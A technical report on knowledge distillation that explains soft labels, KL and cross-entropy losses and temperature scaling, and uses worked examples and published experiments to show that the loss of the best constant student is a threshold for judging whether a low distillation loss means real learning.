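# Knowledge distillation with soft labels: what the KL loss passes from teacher to student, and when it passes nothing

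## Teachers, students, soft labels and the KL loss

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning method that trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to replace a large network, or an ensemble (a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged), with a single network small enough to run in a product. The student may also have the same architecture as the teacher, and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also reviews work in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Most versions compare the two models' output probabilities using a loss function, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

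### One photograph, three classes

A classifier is a model that takes an input and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. Take a classifier of photographs with the classes cat, fox and dog, and give it a picture of a cat. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

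$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class k and $p_k$ is its probability. With logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

| Class | Teacher's logit | Soft label (teacher) | Hard label | Student's output |
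|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1.95 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 |
| fox | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| dog | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Ordinary supervised training uses a hard label, which gives the correct class probability 1 and every other class probability 0. A soft label is the teacher's full distribution for that input. Both give cat the highest probability, but the soft label also includes the teacher's estimate that this animal looks more like a fox than a dog. A photograph of a different cat might get the soft label (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) but the same hard label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which uses the same 70/20/10 split, describes the extra content as similarities between classes that hard labels discard. These similarities are only the teacher's estimates, and as Fang and colleagues point out, a biased or badly calibrated teacher pulls the student toward wrong targets.

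A language model also fits this description, but with more classes. At each position in a text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so each soft label is a list of 128,000 probabilities, and a page of text has hundreds of these lists, one for each position.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

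Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The soft label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.802 nats. A hard label has an entropy of zero, and the uniform label (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has the maximum for three classes, log 3, or about 1.099 nats.

Cross-entropy brings in a second distribution. It keeps the teacher's probabilities p as weights but takes the logarithms of the student's probabilities q:

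$$H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

For the student in the table, with outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), it comes to 0.829 nats. The KL divergence is what remains after subtracting the teacher's own entropy:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} = H(p, q) - H(p)$$

The cat class contributes 0.7 × log(0.7/0.6) = 0.108, the fox 0.2 × log(0.2/0.3) = −0.081, and the dog 0.1 × log(0.1/0.1) = 0. They sum to 0.027 nats, which matches 0.829 − 0.802, the cross-entropy minus the teacher's entropy. A single term can be negative, like the fox's, but the sum never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. This is the forward KL, because the teacher's probabilities weight the terms. Swapping the two models gives the reverse KL, which is 0.029 here. The choice between them matters much more for language models than this small difference suggests.

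If the teacher stays fixed during training, H(p) is constant with respect to the student, so minimizing the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows for next-token prediction. Both losses also have the same derivative with respect to the student's logit for class k, $q_k - p_k$. In the example, this gives −0.1 for cat, +0.1 for fox and 0 for dog, so a training step raises the student's cat logit, lowers its fox logit and leaves its dog logit unchanged. The hard label would give −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1, which pushes the student much harder toward cat and also lowers its dog logit, even though student and teacher already give dog the same probability.

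The two losses give different values in the training log. The same student has a cross-entropy loss of 0.829 and a KL loss of 0.027, and even a perfect copy of the teacher would have a cross-entropy of 0.802, which is the teacher's entropy. To compare two distillation runs, one has to know which loss each run recorded. The two losses also stop being equivalent if the teacher changes during training, because its entropy then changes too.

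### The standard objective

In many applications the correct answers are available alongside the teacher's outputs, and the usual loss includes both. Fang and colleagues write it, for one training example, as

$$L = H(y, q) + \lambda \, D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where y is the hard label, q the student's probabilities, p the teacher's soft label, and λ a positive number that sets the weight of the teacher. The first term is the hard-label loss. Since y has a single 1 in it, this term reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives the correct class, −log 0.6 = 0.511 in the example. The second term is the matching loss, 0.027. Training minimises the average of L over all examples. In the matching loss, implementations usually first divide both models' logits by a temperature, a number that flattens the probabilities when it is greater than 1.

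Notation varies between papers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* uses a single mixing coefficient α between the terms, while Wang and Yoon (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence*, give each term a separate weight and use a cross-entropy where Fang and colleagues use the KL. The meaning of a published "weight of 0.5" therefore depends on which term it multiplies.

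A student that minimises this objective perfectly does not match the teacher. For a single input, the best possible output is the mixture (y + λp)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 and the labels above, that is (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), and its matching loss is 0.072, nearly three times that of the imperfect student in the table. Fang and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian reading. They treat the hard labels as observed data and the teacher's distribution as prior belief about what the student should output, and show that the standard objective yields the most probable student given both. In effect, λ is the number of extra observations of the same photograph that the teacher's distribution is worth, so with λ = 1 the teacher and the recorded label have equal weight.

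Whether to include the hard-label term is an empirical question. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) found that it helped, generally at a considerably lower weight than the soft-label term. They reasoned that a small student typically cannot match the teacher exactly, so it is better for its errors to lean toward the right answer. Mistral made the opposite choice for its small language models. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that training on the forward KL alone gave better results than tuning the weights of a combined loss. The two findings do not directly conflict, because the settings differ so much. In language modelling, the "correct answer" is just the token that came next in some document, which is a noisier guide than the label on a photograph.

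### From compressed ensembles to "dark knowledge"

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil proposed the idea behind knowledge distillation in 2006, under the name model compression. In their method, an ensemble labels a large amount of unlabelled data, and a single small network trains on the ensemble's scores instead of the original labels. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) reports that the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

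Ba and Caruana used the technique to test whether deep networks need their depth. On the TIMIT speech benchmark, a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 units had a phone error rate of 23.1% when trained on the original labels. A similar shallow network trained to reproduce an ensemble of nine convolutional networks had an error rate of 21.6%, slightly lower than that of a network with three hidden layers (21.9%) but well above the ensemble's (18.5%). The shallow network could evidently represent a better function than training on the original labels had found.

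Ba and Caruana trained their students to match the teacher's logits by squared error, rather than its probabilities. In their three-class example, logits of 10, 20 and 30 give probabilities of roughly 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999, so a cross-entropy loss on those probabilities depends almost entirely on the third class. Matching the logits directly lets the student learn from all three classes. Logit regression also beat the KL loss in their tests, but this seems weaker evidence against KL given that Hinton and colleagues showed a year later that the soft-label loss becomes logit matching at high temperature.

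Hinton and colleagues argued that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, which makes it hard to see how to move that knowledge into a network of a different shape. They proposed treating it as the mapping from inputs to outputs. Much of the information about that mapping is in the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers. For example, a model is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. A hard label omits these relative probabilities.

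The phrase "dark knowledge" comes from the slides of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's talk *Dark knowledge* and does not occur in their paper. One slide shows a picture of a dog for which an ensemble gives dog a probability of 0.9, cat 0.1, cow one in a million and car one in a billion. Softening with a temperature raises cow to 0.05 and car to 0.005. The original probabilities also ranked cow above car, but both were too small to affect the loss.

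The experiments in the 2015 paper were small but supported distillation. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained on hard labels, and a larger, heavily regularised one made 67. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the larger network's soft labels. The baseline of 146 had no regularisation, so some of the improvement might have come from any method that discourages overconfidence. That explanation is less plausible for a second experiment, in which Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they adjusted one number, the student's built-in bias against answering "3", it classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. It must have learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" in the soft labels of other digits.

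### Where the method is in use in 2026

The most familiar use of distillation is still making smaller models. Mistral built the Ministral 3 family by cutting parts out of a larger language model, distilling a teacher into what remained, and then cutting again. But the same loss is now also used to combine models. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled more than ten of them into one student, using the reverse KL on text the student had generated. This step replaced a reinforcement learning stage used in the previous version.

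Distillation can also teach a model a behaviour when there is no stronger model to copy. Song and Zheng describe methods in which the teacher is a version of the student given extra text, such as a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. The student learns to give the same outputs without that text. A related method trains image models without labels, using a running average of the student's own past parameters as the teacher. Fang and colleagues classify this method as self-distillation and cite work on it by Caron and colleagues from 2021.

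### What does a low loss show?

In all of these cases, a low matching loss, such as 0.027 nats, does not by itself show that the student has learned what the teacher knows. The loss is an average distance between their outputs, and what a small distance shows about learning depends on how much the teacher's outputs vary. Suppose the teacher gives every photograph in the collection, whether of a cat, a fox or a dog, something very close to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A student that returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every photograph, without using the image at all, would also have a loss of about 0.027 nats.

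A student can pick up traits of its teacher from outputs that have no visible connection to those traits, so a low loss may also come with more transfer than anyone intended. The rest of this report examines what a low loss does show and what else to measure before relying on it. We can work out part of this from the teacher's labels alone, before training starts.

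## Measuring what the teacher's labels carry, and the loss of a student that ignores its input

A constant student gives the same output distribution for every input, so its loss depends only on that distribution and the teacher's labels. Before training starts, we can draw the lowest value of this loss as a threshold on the loss curve. A student whose loss stays above the threshold has done no better than the best constant student.

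### The loss of a constant student

Write $p_x$ for the teacher's soft label for input x, and $\bar p$ for the average of these labels over all inputs. A constant student outputs the same distribution q every time. Its expected matching loss, with the forward KL, is

$$\mathbb{E}_x D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p_x(k) \log \frac{p_x(k)}{q(k)}$$

Multiplying and dividing by $\bar p(k)$ inside the logarithm splits it into two sums:

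$$= \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p_x(k) \log \frac{p_x(k)}{\bar p(k)} + \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p_x(k) \log \frac{\bar p(k)}{q(k)}$$

The first sum is the average KL divergence between each label and the average label. In the second sum the logarithm no longer depends on x, so averaging over the inputs only turns $p_x(k)$ into $\bar p(k)$:

$$= \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, \bar p)}_{I} + D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q)$$

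Only the last term depends on the student, and it is zero when q equals $\bar p$. The best constant student therefore outputs the average label, and its loss is I, the teacher information.

I is also the mutual information between the input and a class drawn at random from its soft label. Someone who does not know the input faces an uncertainty about the class of $H(\bar p)$, the entropy of the average label. Someone who knows the input faces $H(p_x)$. The difference is what the input reveals on average, which gives the most convenient formula for computing it:

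$$I = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_x H(p_x)$$

Zhang, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *A Testable Certificate for Constant Collapse in Teacher-Guided VAEs*, prove this identity and use it to build a test for variational autoencoders (VAEs). These networks compress an input into a short code and rebuild the input from the code. A student with a loss below I must vary with its input, because no constant student can have a loss that low. The paper calls such a result a certificate. The split is a standard property of the KL divergence.

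### Two worked cases

Suppose a data set contains two equally common inputs, with the soft labels (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average label is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each label has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the teacher information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. A student that outputs (0.5, 0.5) for every input has a loss of 0.368 nats. A student that outputs (0.6, 0.4) for every input has a loss of 0.388 nats, which is higher by 0.020 nats, the KL divergence between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4).

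Now let 99% of the inputs have the label (0.99, 0.01) and the other 1% the label (0.01, 0.99). The teacher is more confident on every input than in the first case, but the threshold is only 0.041 nats because the average label, (0.9802, 0.0198), is close to the label of nearly every input. A student that always outputs this average has a loss of 0.003 nats on each common input and 3.83 nats on each rare one, so the rare inputs account for 93% of its total loss. It also agrees with the teacher's top choice 99% of the time, so the usual agreement score would not reveal that it ignores its input either.

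The same loss means different things in the two cases. A loss of 0.027 nats, like that of the cat-photograph student in the previous section, is 93% below a threshold of 0.368 but only 35% below a threshold of 0.041.

### Labels that carry little, and estimating the threshold

Labels commonly become uninformative in three ways. The teacher may spread its probability evenly over the classes, because it has had little training or because a high temperature has flattened its outputs. It may give every input the same label, even if that label is sharp. Or one class may dominate the data, as in fraud detection, where almost every transaction is legitimate.

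| Teacher's labels | Entropy of the average label | Average entropy of the labels | Teacher information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform over three classes, for every input | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for every input | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0 |
| one dominant class (99% and 1%) | 0.097 | 0.056 | 0.041 |
| two equally common, opposite labels | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

Looking at individual labels does not reveal the problem. Even (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) carries nothing if every photograph gets it.

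Estimating the threshold takes one pass of the teacher over the training inputs. During the pass, one keeps two running totals, the sum of the soft labels (K numbers, one per class) and the sum of their entropies. Dividing both by the number of inputs gives the average label and the average entropy, and the formula above gives the threshold from these. If the training pipeline already stores the teacher's labels, this takes almost no extra computation.

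The estimate should use all of the data, or a large sample, rather than one batch. A small sample's average label fits that sample better than the true average would, so the estimate comes out too low. For confident labels, the shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2n) nats with K classes and n inputs, which is 0.19 nats for 100 classes and a batch of 256. The estimate also cannot exceed log n, or 5.5 nats for that batch. Each label from a language model covers a hundred thousand tokens or more, so a threshold estimated from a few thousand positions can be badly wrong.

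All of this assumes that the teacher stays fixed. If the teacher is updated from the student during training, its labels can lose their information. *Panda* (2025), which applies self-distillation to particle-detector data, describes two ways this can happen. The output can collapse to a uniform distribution or to a single class, and the KL loss is zero in both cases.

### Students that only tell groups apart

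Students seldom fail completely. One that separates cats from dogs but misses every finer distinction is not constant, and its loss will be well below the threshold. The identity extends to this case. Suppose the student sorts the inputs into groups and gives a single output $q_g$ for each group g. Within a group it is a constant student, so its loss there is the group's own teacher information plus the KL divergence between the group's average label $\bar p_g$ and $q_g$. Averaging over the groups gives

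$$L = (I - I_G) + \mathbb{E}_g D_{KL}(\bar p_g \,\|\, q_g), \qquad I_G = \mathbb{E}_g D_{KL}(\bar p_g \,\|\, \bar p)$$

$I_G$ is the part of the teacher information that the grouping carries. The best student of this kind outputs each group's average teacher label and has a loss of $I - I_G$. Any other output increases the loss by the second term, which measures the mismatch between the student's output for each group and the teacher's average label.

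In a dataset of four equally common photographs, two show cats and have the labels (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for cat, fox and dog. The other two show dogs and have the labels (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7). The average label is (0.425, 0.15, 0.425), and the teacher information is 0.210 nats. A student that can only distinguish cats from dogs outputs (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) for both cats and (0.15, 0.15, 0.7) for both dogs. This grouping carries 0.193 nats of the teacher information, so the student's loss is the remaining 0.017 nats.

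Dividing by the threshold gives a normalised score that one can compare between teachers:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{L}{I}$$

A perfect copy of the teacher scores 1 and the best constant student scores 0. The cat-or-dog student scores 0.92, although it has learned only what hard labels would have taught it. It misses the other 0.017 nats, which are the within-class information that remains once the true class is known, such as which cats look like foxes. A student can therefore score near 1 without learning the information that soft labels are meant to add.

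A teacher's training affects how much within-class information it provides. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) measures how much information the difference between two classes' logits carries about the input, using 600 training examples from those classes. For a teacher trained with label smoothing, that information ended only slightly above log 2, which is just enough to identify the class. *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) describes teachers trained to carry more within-class information, and their students gained up to 3.32% in accuracy.

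The group formula is related to an older result in *The information bottleneck method*, where Tishby, Pereira and Bialek looked for the best way to compress an input while keeping what it reveals about a second variable. They derived the KL divergence between an input's distribution and its group's distribution as the measure of what the compression loses. Zhang, Peng and Zhang (2026) prove the formula in *RST*, a follow-up to their certificate paper, for any representation computed from the input, including a network's internal code. Because the misfit is never negative, the threshold minus the loss is a lower bound on the information that the representation carries about the teacher's classes. The normalised score is then a lower bound on the share of the teacher information that the representation carries.

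A low or negative score is harder to interpret, because lost information and misfit both lower it. In the certificate paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a VAE variant whose outputs carried 1.99 nats of information about the input, yet its loss was 7.28 nats above the threshold. It had never trained on the teacher's labels, and its outputs varied in ways that had little to do with them. In an example from the follow-up, the code held the right information but the readout did not extract it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 20 broad classes, a fixed readout of the code gave a loss 3.09 nats above the threshold. A new linear layer, fitted to the same frozen code, gave a loss 1.08 nats below it. It is therefore worth refitting a student's last layer before concluding that the student has learned nothing.

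The follow-up also shows that the raw loss can be misleading when the labels change. Zhang and colleagues trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 images with a matching loss, first on informative labels and then on shuffled or random ones. Shuffling gave each image another image's label, while the random labels had no connection with the images.

| Labels | Teacher information (nats) | Matching loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
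| original | 2.73 | 0.842 | 0.69 |
| degraded, milder | 0.92 | 0.384 | 0.58 |
| degraded, stronger | 0.32 | 0.177 | 0.45 |
| shuffled | 2.73 | 2.569 | 0.06 |
| random | 0.37 | 0.372 | −0.01 |

Students trained on the strongly degraded labels have the lowest loss, and those trained on the random labels have a much lower loss than those trained on the original labels. The score, unlike the loss, ranks the students sensibly. The shuffled labels show a limit of the threshold, which measures how much the labels vary between inputs. Shuffling preserves this variation but destroys any pattern a student could learn. The shuffled labels' small positive score of 0.06 comes from the training images, where a network can memorise some of the pairings. In a separate synthetic test on held-out data, the student's loss was 1.536 nats with shuffled labels and 0.153 with properly matched labels, against a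 threshold of 1.429.

### How training leaves the constant student

By the derivative given in the previous section, gradient descent at the best constant student pushes the logits for input x in the direction

$$p_x - \bar p$$

In the first worked case this is (+0.4, −0.4) for one input and (−0.4, +0.4) for the other. The two pushes cancel, as they do in every case, because the average of $p_x$ is $\bar p$ by definition. No change that affects all inputs equally can therefore lower the loss further.

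The last layer of a network usually computes the logits as $W h(x) + b$, where $h(x)$ is the feature vector from the layers below, $W$ is a weight matrix and $b$ is a bias vector. At the best constant student, the gradient for $b$ is zero and the gradient for $W$ is minus the covariance between the teacher's labels and the features. If the features vary with the labels, $W$ starts to change and the student begins to distinguish inputs. If the lower layers produce the same features for every input, the covariance is zero and training stops. Zhang and colleagues give the general condition for training to continue, which is that some small change in the parameters must move the logits in a way that correlates with $p_x - \bar p$. They note that a larger weight on the matching loss may not help when this condition fails.

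If the student's features do respond to the input, the student can easily move away from a constant output. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues consider a student that moves a fraction α of the way, in logits, from the average label to the teacher's label for each input. Its loss is at most (1 − α) times the threshold and falls fastest at the start. In the first worked case, α = 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.368 to 0.286, 22% of the possible reduction. With lightly smoothed labels for the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, the same α lowers the loss by 0.627 of a possible 2.846 nats, again 22%. The constant student is therefore not a minimum of the loss when the labels vary. A real network may still be unable to follow this path, because it can change its logits only through its weights.

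Early in ordinary training, a network often behaves much like the constant student. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks first learn to output the average label whatever the input, and only later learn to use the input. They proved this for deep linear networks with bias terms and observed it in convolutional networks on tasks built from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bias terms drive the effect, although correlations among the inputs can produce it without them. Their main experiments used hard labels and a squared-error loss, but the average label is the best constant output under both that loss and the KL loss. A distillation loss that levels off near the threshold early in training is therefore no cause for alarm, unless it is still there many epochs later, when it probably is.

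### A test on variational autoencoders

Zhang and colleagues wanted to detect posterior collapse, a failure in which a VAE's code stops depending on the input. Their teacher was a Gaussian mixture model, which gives each image a probability for every cluster. They fitted it to the VAE's features after a short warm-up. The student was a small output head whose only input was the code, so a constant code would make its output constant. They trained each model in three ways: with the full objective, without the matching loss, and with a "rescue" that continued the second run with the matching loss restored. The CIFAR-100 results were as follows.

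| Seed | Run | Threshold | Matching loss | Student information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full | 0.692 | 0.038 | 0.632 | 0.94 |
| 0 | matching loss off | 0.639 | 4.605 | 0.000007 | −6.2 |
| 0 | rescue | 0.698 | 0.060 | 0.661 | 0.91 |
| 1 | full | 0.777 | 0.066 | 0.698 | 0.91 |
| 1 | matching loss off | 0.602 | 4.605 | 0.000006 | −6.6 |
| 1 | rescue | 0.748 | 0.078 | 0.640 | 0.90 |
| 2 | full | 0.269 | 0.040 | 0.268 | 0.85 |
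| 2 | matching loss off | 0.160 | 4.605 | 0.000011 | −27.7 |
| 2 | rescue | 0.429 | 0.049 | 0.421 | 0.89 |

Student information is computed like teacher information, but from the student's outputs. It is zero for a constant student, which gives the same output for every input. Seed 2's teacher failed the quality check because at least one cluster contained too few images. In the two seeds that passed, the best constant student would have a loss between 0.60 and 0.78 nats.

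The full and rescued runs are far below their thresholds, as the theory requires of students that use their input. The collapsed runs are weaker evidence because they were trained without the matching loss, so their students were almost certain to match the teacher poorly. Their loss of 4.605 is log 100, the loss of a uniform prediction over 100 clusters when the labels are almost hard. Another term in the objective, which stayed on, pulls the student's average output toward uniform. In seed 0 the identity splits the 4.605 into 0.639 nats of teacher information and 3.966 nats for the distance between the average label and the uniform one. A student that collapsed while training on the matching loss would settle near 0.64. The experiment does not include such a student, so it does not show how well the threshold separates collapsed from healthy runs when both are trained to match the teacher.

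The rescue runs are more useful. They started from students whose outputs barely depended on the input and ended with losses between 0.05 and 0.08, so the students' features still varied enough at the start for gradient descent to reduce the loss.

The threshold also changes within a single seed. The seed-2 teacher carried 4.33 nats when Zhang and colleagues selected it, but it carries between 0.16 and 0.43 in the table. They mention that the labels move with the encoder because the cluster probabilities are recomputed from it, so the most likely explanation is that most images drifted into a few clusters as the encoder trained. A threshold of 0.69 with nearly hard labels is what an even split between two of the 100 available clusters would give. The seed-0 student did capture 0.94 of the information in its teacher's labels, but those labels carried very little. Reporting the threshold next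 to the score would make this visible in any distillation run.

### Loss and threshold must come from the same inputs

For Tiny-ImageNet-200, a larger set of photographs, Zhang and colleagues stored the teacher's labels before training, which fixed the threshold at 5.197 nats for all three kinds of run. Averaged over three seeds, the loss was 0.073 nats for the full runs, 0.071 for the rescued runs, and 5.113 for the runs with the matching loss off. In the runs with the matching loss off, the student information was 0.00006 nats, so the student was nearly constant. Its loss was still 0.085 nats below the threshold, although a constant student's loss cannot be below the threshold.

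The published margin for these runs is −0.015, which has the correct sign because Zhang and colleagues subtract a safety buffer of 0.1 nats. With the 0.05 buffer from their own sensitivity check, the margin becomes +0.035, and the test would have classified a collapsed student as a working one.

The result does not strictly contradict the theorem, which covers only students whose output is exactly constant. If there are 200 clusters (a threshold of 5.197 needs at least 181), a student that raised the probability of each image's correct cluster from 0.500% to 0.544% would lower its loss by 0.085 nats, while its outputs would carry only about 0.00002 nats of information. But the student would have to favor the correct cluster on almost every image, and with the matching loss off, it had no training signal to identify that cluster.

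It seems more likely that the loss and the threshold were computed from different sets of labels. If the student's output was uniform, as on CIFAR-100, a loss of 5.113 means that the labels had an average entropy of 0.186 nats, whereas a threshold of 5.197 requires an average entropy of at most 0.101 nats. Zhang and colleagues do not state which images they used for each number, so the cause could be different photographs, altered copies of the same ones, or some smoothing of the labels inside the loss. In the follow-up, they computed the average label, the threshold and the loss for their main image benchmarks on the same training images, and they point out that the identity is exact only under that condition.

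A mismatch can cause an error much larger than 0.085 nats. For the earlier labels (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the threshold computed on a balanced set is 0.368 nats. If the loss is measured on a stream in which 90% of the inputs have the first label, a constant student that outputs (0.82, 0.18) has a loss of 0.146 nats. Its apparent score is then 0.60, even though it ignores its input.

Data augmentation causes the same problem. Some training recipes query the teacher on blends of two images. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) attributes part of the extra entropy in the teacher's labels on such blends to the teacher's confusion on inputs unlike those it trained on. A threshold computed from the original photographs does not apply to a loss on the blends. To get the right threshold, one has to run the teacher on the blended images and average those labels.

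A separate question is whether a positive margin would hold on inputs nobody has tested. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues give a bound for a known average label, provided that neither it nor the student gives any class a probability below some floor η. With confidence 1 − δ, the true margin is at least the margin measured on n random inputs minus

$$\log\frac{1}{\eta}\,\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

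For the worked case with the dominant class, a floor of 0.01, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, this allowance is 0.125 nats, three times the threshold. Even a perfect student would need about 92,000 inputs to pass. The bound is conservative, but it shows that learning is hard to demonstrate when the labels carry so little information.

The threshold depends on the temperature as well as on the choice of inputs. Dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature changes the labels, so a threshold computed at one temperature can't be used to judge a loss computed at another.

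## Setting the temperature and computing the loss

The temperature T divides the logits of both models before the softmax. With $v_k$ for the teacher's logits and $z_k$ for the student's, the outputs for class k are

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}, \qquad q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1, the softmax gives the ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature applies only during training, and the finished student runs at T = 1.

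### Small probabilities and what the temperature does to them

The forward KL weights each class by the teacher's probability for it, so classes with tiny probabilities hardly count. Hinton and colleagues illustrate this with two handwritten 2s. The teacher gives one of them a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and for the other the two probabilities are swapped. These probabilities show which 2 looks like a 3 and which looks like a 7. But a student that predicts the average of the two labels for both images has a loss of only 0.0000007 nats, which is too small for training to teach it the difference.

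Raising T brings the probabilities closer together. If one class is r times as likely as another at T = 1, it is $r^{1/T}$ times as likely at temperature T. A ratio of a million to one becomes 32 to one at T = 4 and two to one at T = 20. With only these three classes, the numbers are:

| T | Label for the first image (2, 3, 7) | Loss of a student that cannot tell the images apart (nats) |
|---|---|---|
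| 1 | (0.999999, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹) | 0.0000007 |
| 4 | (0.964, 0.030, 0.005) | 0.0097 |
| 20 | (0.539, 0.270, 0.191) | 0.0068 |

At T = 4 the difference between the two images counts for about 14,000 times as much as at T = 1.

### The gradient and the T-squared factor

The student's logit $z_k$ enters the loss only as $z_k/T$. The derivative with respect to $z_k/T$ is $q_k - p_k$, as it was without a temperature, and the chain rule adds a factor of 1/T:

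$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{T}(q_k - p_k)$$

When T is large compared with the logits, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$. If there are K classes and each model's logits sum to zero, the denominator of each softmax is then close to K, and the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial z_k} \approx \frac{1}{KT^2}(z_k - v_k)$$

At high temperature, the gradient of the KL loss with respect to the student's logits is approximately the gradient of the squared error between the two models' logits, divided by $2KT^2$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Distillation then becomes logit matching, the method Ba and Caruana used. If the logits do not sum to zero, the same result holds after subtracting each model's mean logit, which does not change the KL.

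The gradient of the matching loss shrinks roughly as 1/T². One factor of 1/T comes from the chain rule, and the other from the teacher's and student's probabilities moving closer together as T rises. Raising T from 2 to 10 therefore weakens this gradient by a factor of roughly 25, while the hard-label term, computed at T = 1, keeps its strength. Hinton and colleagues multiply the matching loss by T² when they combine it with hard labels, so that the balance between the two terms stays roughly the same as the temperature changes.

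Multiplying the loss by T² does harm when T is below 1, because it shrinks the gradient toward zero as T falls. In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) therefore recommend multiplying by the larger of T and T². They also showed that as T approaches zero, the gradient depends only on which class each model ranks first, and it vanishes when the two agree.

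### The threshold at higher temperatures

The threshold set by the best constant student falls quickly as the temperature rises. For the labels (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) from the previous section, it takes these values:

| T | Label for the first input | Threshold (nats) | Threshold × T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.900, 0.100) | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 2 | (0.750, 0.250) | 0.131 | 0.523 |
| 4 | (0.634, 0.366) | 0.036 | 0.581 |
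| 20 | (0.527, 0.473) | 0.0015 | 0.602 |

The limit of 0.60 in the last column follows from logit matching. At high temperature, T² times the loss is half the squared difference between the two models' centred logits (each logit minus the model's mean logit for that input), averaged over the classes. The best constant student outputs the teacher's average centred logit for each class, so its loss times T² is half the variance of the teacher's centred logits across inputs, again averaged over the classes. Here each class's centred logit is +1.10 for one input and −1.10 for the other, so the variance is 1.21 and half of it is 0.60.

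A student that ignores its input can reach an unscaled loss of 0.0015 nats at T = 20, so a loss that small does not by itself show a close match to the teacher. For a loss to be comparable with its threshold, both must include the T² factor or both must omit it. The factor cancels in the normalised score.

The score depends on the temperature because raising T gives more weight to the distinctions that soft labels are supposed to add. In the earlier example of four photographs, the cat-or-dog student scores 0.92 at T = 1. At high temperature, the within-class share of the teacher information rises from 8% to 16%, and the same student scores 0.84.

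### Choosing a temperature for image classifiers

Hinton and colleagues found that the best temperature depended on the size of the student. On handwritten digits, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results when the student had 300 or more units in each of its two hidden layers. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. They pointed out that a teacher's most negative logits may hold useful knowledge, but may also be mostly noise because ordinary training barely constrains them. An intermediate temperature lets the student largely ignore these logits, which seems to help when the student is too small to learn everything the teacher knows.

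Much higher temperatures can work for larger students. In *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation*, Frank and Davis (2026) tested nine temperatures from 1 to 40 and found that accuracy mostly rose up to T = 10 and then levelled off. On CIFAR-100, a randomly initialised ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-50 teacher reached 84.2% accuracy at T = 1 and 85.0% at T = 20. With a vision transformer as the teacher, the student reached 82.4% at T = 1 and 84.2% at T = 40.

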